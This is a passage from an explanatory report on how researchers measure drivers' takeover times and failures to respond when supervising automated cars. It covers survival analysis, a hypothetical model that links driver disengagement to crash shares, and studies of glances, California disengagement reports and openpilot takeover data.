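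Researchers also remove responses for other reasons. DinparastDjadid and colleagues started with 764 responses and dropped 116, or 15 percent. They excluded takeovers that came before the request, less than 0.15 seconds after it (too fast to be a reaction) or more than 12 seconds after it. The slowest remaining response took 6.47 seconds. They suggest that future studies could use a two-part model that estimates whether a driver responds at all and, if so, how long the response takes.

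*Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) trained a machine-learning model on the averages that Zhang and colleagues had collected, after dropping the longest, 19.79 seconds, as an outlier. That was reasonable, because the figure came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, where nobody had to hurry. But the remaining data included no average above 8.7 seconds and no drivers who failed to respond, so the model cannot predict when a driver will fail to take over.

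Selective reporting can also make drivers look worse. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, 15 of 23 participants intervened only after the car had passed a reference point in a staged failure. Four of the 15 came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, and one of them crashed. The paper's plot of these near misses includes only participants who intervened late, so its proportions do not apply to all 23.

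A missing response isn't always dangerous. Mole and colleagues could measure a takeover in only 85.6 percent of the trials they analysed, because the others ended before the driver acted. Many of the steering failures they tested were so mild that the car would have taken much longer than the trial to leave the road. Counting every missing response as a failure would therefore be as misleading as ignoring them all.

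Survival analysis, which statisticians developed to study lifespans, can keep these cases. *survAIval* (2023) applies it to pedal use in a driving simulator. For takeovers, a driver "survives" for as long as they have not responded, and the survival curve S(t) gives the share of drivers who still have not responded t seconds after the request. The usual way to estimate it is the Kaplan–Meier method, which starts the curve at 1 and multiplies it at each response by:

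1 − (drivers responding at that moment ÷ drivers still under observation who have not yet responded)

A driver whose recording ends without a response is "right-censored", meaning the researcher knows only that any response would have come after the recording ended. That driver still counts in the denominator up to that point. *Integrating survival analysis and machine learning for modeling overtaking duration* treats overtaking manoeuvres that were only partly visible in its drone footage the same way.

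Suppose ten drivers have 7 seconds to take over. Eight respond, after 1.5, 1.8, 2.0, 2.3, 2.6, 3.0, 3.8 and 5.0 seconds, and two never do. The average of the eight is 2.75 seconds, which would look unremarkable beside the published figures. The survival curve drops to 0.9 at 1.5 seconds and to 0.2 at 5 seconds, then stays there until the collision, which shows the fifth of drivers that the average leaves out.

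The same thing happened in an experiment on manual driving with simulated sight loss, reported in *Effects of driver compensatory behaviour on risks of critical pedestrian collisions*. All drivers braked for every pedestrian when they had normal vision, but some did not brake at all with the simulated sight loss, and the survival curves ended at 0.02 in one condition and 0.13 in the other.

The Kaplan–Meier method assumes that drivers whose recordings end early would have gone on to respond much like the rest. That is reasonable if the equipment failed, but not if the driver crashed. Researchers can avoid the problem by comparing drivers who had the same time budget and reading the curve's height at the moment of collision.

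### A worked example with invented numbers

The figures in this example are hypothetical, not estimates for any real car. They show how a short average takeover time, a few failures to respond and a set of crash files can come from the same population.

Suppose attentive drivers' takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, meaning the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve. The median is 2.5 seconds and the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.45. The mean is then 2.5 × e^(0.45² ÷ 2), or about 2.8 seconds, which is 11 percent above the median and close to the 12 percent in Zhang and colleagues' data. Suppose also that the time budget is 7 seconds and anyone who takes longer crashes.

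To find the share who are too late, take the distance between 7 seconds and the median on the logarithmic scale and divide it by the standard deviation:

ln(7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ 0.45 ≈ 2.29

About 1.1 percent of a bell curve lies more than 2.29 standard deviations above its centre, so about 1.1 percent of attentive drivers crash. This share depends heavily on the shape of the tail, since an ordinary bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation would put only 0.06 percent of drivers beyond 7 seconds.

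Now suppose that 5 percent of hazards meet a disengaged driver, who fails to respond in time on 90 percent of occasions. The share of hazards that end in a crash becomes:

(0.05 × 0.90) + (0.95 × 0.011) ≈ 0.056, or 5.6 percent

In every 1,000 hazards, disengaged drivers account for 45 crashes and attentive drivers for 10 or 11. Disengaged drivers therefore have about 81 percent of the crashes, although they meet 5 percent of the hazards.

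The average takeover time barely changes, even though the crash rate rises fivefold. If a researcher counts only drivers who respond within 7 seconds, the average for attentive drivers alone is 2.70 seconds. Adding the few disengaged drivers who respond in time, and assuming they take 6 seconds, raises it to 2.72 seconds.

A small experiment could miss the disengaged drivers. Gold and colleagues analysed 28 participants. Even if the researchers had drawn them at random from this population and let them behave as they would on the road, there would be a 28 percent chance that no disengaged driver failed to respond.

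The next table varies the share of hazards that meet a disengaged driver and leaves everything else the same.

| Hazards that meet a disengaged driver | Hazards that end in a crash | Crashes that involve a disengaged driver |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 0% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 45% |
| 2% | 2.9% | 62% |
| 5% | 5.6% | 81% |
| 10% | 10.0% | 90% |
| 20% | 18.9% | 95% |

Even when 1 percent of drivers are disengaged, they have nearly half the crashes. As that figure rises above about 5 percent, their share of crashes levels off, but the crash rate keeps climbing. An investigator who found disengaged drivers in 90 percent of crashes in one year and 95 percent in another might think little had changed, although the proportion of drivers who were disengaged had doubled.

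The other assumptions matter too. If disengaged drivers failed only half the time, 3.6 percent of hazards would end in a crash, and disengaged drivers would account for 70 percent of those crashes. The 7-second cut-off is also generous, because a driver at motorway speed may have to start braking about 2 seconds before impact to stop in time. With a 5-second cut-off, 6.2 percent of attentive drivers would be too late, and the disengaged drivers' share of crashes would fall from 81 to 43 percent. Small changes in the time available can therefore determine whether the typical crash involves a disengaged driver or an attentive one who was slow.

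### What crash files leave out

In the main example, about 944 of every 1,000 hazards end safely, so investigators never see them. Crash files can show what share of crashes involved disengaged drivers, but very different rates of disengagement can produce the same share. If the time budget were 10 seconds instead of 7 and attentive drivers responded as before, only 0.1 percent of them would respond too late. Disengaged drivers would then account for 81 percent of crashes, as in the main example, even if they met only about 0.5 percent of hazards. That is a tenth of the disengagement in the main example, and there would be about a tenth as many crashes per hazard.

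Researchers cannot tell how often supervising drivers fail from NHTSA's hundreds of Autopilot crashes alone, because they would also need to know how many similar hazards drivers handled without a crash. The crash files are still good evidence on other matters, such as what a driver was doing before a particular crash and whether the car's monitoring detected it.

### Glances in everyday driving

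Recordings of ordinary trips are the most likely source of the missing rates, such as how often drivers using automation look away from the road. In *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021) used glances recorded around 290 occasions when drivers switched off Autopilot on a highway to build a statistical model. It generates realistic sequences of glances, including how long each lasts and where the driver looks next. Another researcher could simulate hazards during these sequences and count how often the driver would have been looking away.

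All 290 occasions were routine, and the driver chose when to take over. The model therefore describes people who had chosen to drive again, and it includes no responses to hazards.

*Visual attention and steering wheel control* reports on 16 Tesla owners in free-flowing highway traffic. As soon as they engaged Autopilot, they looked down and at the centre console more, and the proportion of hands-free driving rose by 32 percent. The group is small, but drivers can evidently relax their supervision without a long uneventful stretch beforehand, which fits the timing of the Delray Beach crash.

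In *A reference model for driver attention in automation*, Morando, Victor and Dozza used eye trackers in cars on real roads to compare drivers' glances with and without steering and speed assistance. The crash investigations lack this comparison with manual driving.

Even complete glance data would not directly show what share of hazards occur while the driver is disengaged. The Uber operator in Tempe looked down for 34 percent of the time her car was moving, but most of her glances were too short to use up a 7-second budget on their own. If a hazard had appeared at a random moment, she would often have had some time left after looking up. Glance data can also understate disengagement, because a driver can look at the road without registering what is there, as some of Victor and colleagues' participants did on the test track.

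### Test drivers in California

California requires every company that tests automated cars on its public roads to report each year how often the automation disengaged. Seven companies, including Bosch, Google and Nissan, filed their first reports on 1 January 2016 (*Analysis of autopilot disengagements occurring during autonomous vehicle testing*, 2017). In the early reports, companies also had to state how long the driver took to resume control, according to *Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time* (2019).

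Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, were among the first to analyse these response times. They also found that accidents rose closely in line with miles driven in autonomous mode.

Unlike crash files, the California reports include takeovers that went well. Those for September 2014 to November 2016 list 5,328 disengagements over about 1.1 million miles, and 42 of these disengagements (0.8 percent) led to accidents. This percentage isn't the failure rate of drivers facing a hazard, because a disengagement can happen when nothing is in the way.

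The drivers were also unusual, since their job was to watch a prototype. The companies measured the times themselves, perhaps in different ways. Company averages varied widely in the 1,143 real-car takeovers that Liang and colleagues cite, from 0.83 seconds at one manufacturer to 3.10 at another. The overall average is close to the lower figure, probably because most of the cases came from the faster manufacturers.

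A driver who never takes over may also have no response time to report, and a recorded time can be misleading. The Tempe operator steered only at the last instant, but this would have counted as an extremely fast takeover if timed from the alert.

### Takeovers by ordinary owners

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) contains the largest of the recent collections, with 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models. Each takeover has road video and vehicle data from 10 seconds before the automation switched off to 10 seconds after. The recordings come from cars fitted with openpilot, driver-assistance software that owners can add themselves. In about two-thirds of the clips, the car's factory system was driving and openpilot only recorded.

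Most of these takeovers were unrelated to a failure. In about 60 percent, the driver was turning, changing lanes or stopping for a traffic light or sign. For their main analysis, Wang and Zhou kept 6,206 takeovers in which the car continued along its lane or behind another vehicle.

In many cases the automation issued no takeover request, so the researchers timed events from the moment it switched off. In 65.6 percent of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to brake or steer before the switch-off, though typically by only 0.08 seconds. Timing from the switch-off would therefore give most of these drivers a takeover time of zero or less.

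Wang and Zhou also examined 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5 percent of them, the time to collision fell lower in the next 5 seconds than it had been in the previous 5. Because the vehicle ahead was lost from some recordings, and others ended when the driver switched the automation back on, they used the Kaplan–Meier method to estimate how long the conflicts lasted. They estimated that half had eased after about 2.1 seconds and three-quarters within 5 seconds. The driver's first input therefore often came while the danger was still growing, which is consistent with simulator studies that found recovery takes longer than takeover.

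This collection cannot show how often drivers fail to take over, because it includes a clip only if a takeover happened. The released files also contain no video of the driver, so they cannot show who was looking away before a takeover. And people who install openpilot and share their recordings may differ from other owners.

Wang and Zhou studied 1,887 episodes in which an automated car was closing on the vehicle ahead. The automation switched off within 3 seconds in 308 of them, or 16 percent, but this figure does not show how often drivers take over, because the researchers selected up to two episodes without a takeover for each one with a takeover. Takeovers were more likely when the gap was closing faster than a model of human braking predicted, which suggests that drivers step in when the car closes a gap faster than they would.

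TD2D, which Wang and Zhou list for comparison, contains physiological and eye data from 500 takeovers by 50 distracted drivers, all in a simulator. *BATON* (2026) is a benchmark for studying switches into and out of automation in everyday driving. Neither can replace data on how often drivers should have switched but did not.

### Continuous recordings

Measuring how often drivers fail to respond requires recordings of whole trips, including hours when nobody took over. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has one of the larger sets, with 122 participants and 511,000 miles in cars with partial automation, by Wang and Zhou's count. Researchers often use only part of it because synchronising video with vehicle data takes a lot of work. *Modeling Driver-Automation Interaction using A Naturalistic Multimodal Driving Dataset* (2022) uses two drivers, 98 trips and about 97 hours. It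 found that even small steering movements and speed changes led to Autopilot disengagements, but two people cannot represent all drivers.

Insurance researchers in the United States recorded 14 drivers new to partial automation during a month with a 2020 Tesla Model 3. The study can show whether habits change with exposure, but 14 drivers will meet few emergencies in a month.

Even the full MIT set is too small to study severe crashes directly. At the Swedish crash rate that Victor and colleagues cite, its 511,000 miles of driving would produce about 0.02 severe or fatal crashes. Researchers would have to count milder events instead, such as a car ahead braking sharply, and check each time whether the driver was watching and how they responded. They would then have to assume that the drivers who miss mild events are the ones who would miss a stopped car at 70 mph.
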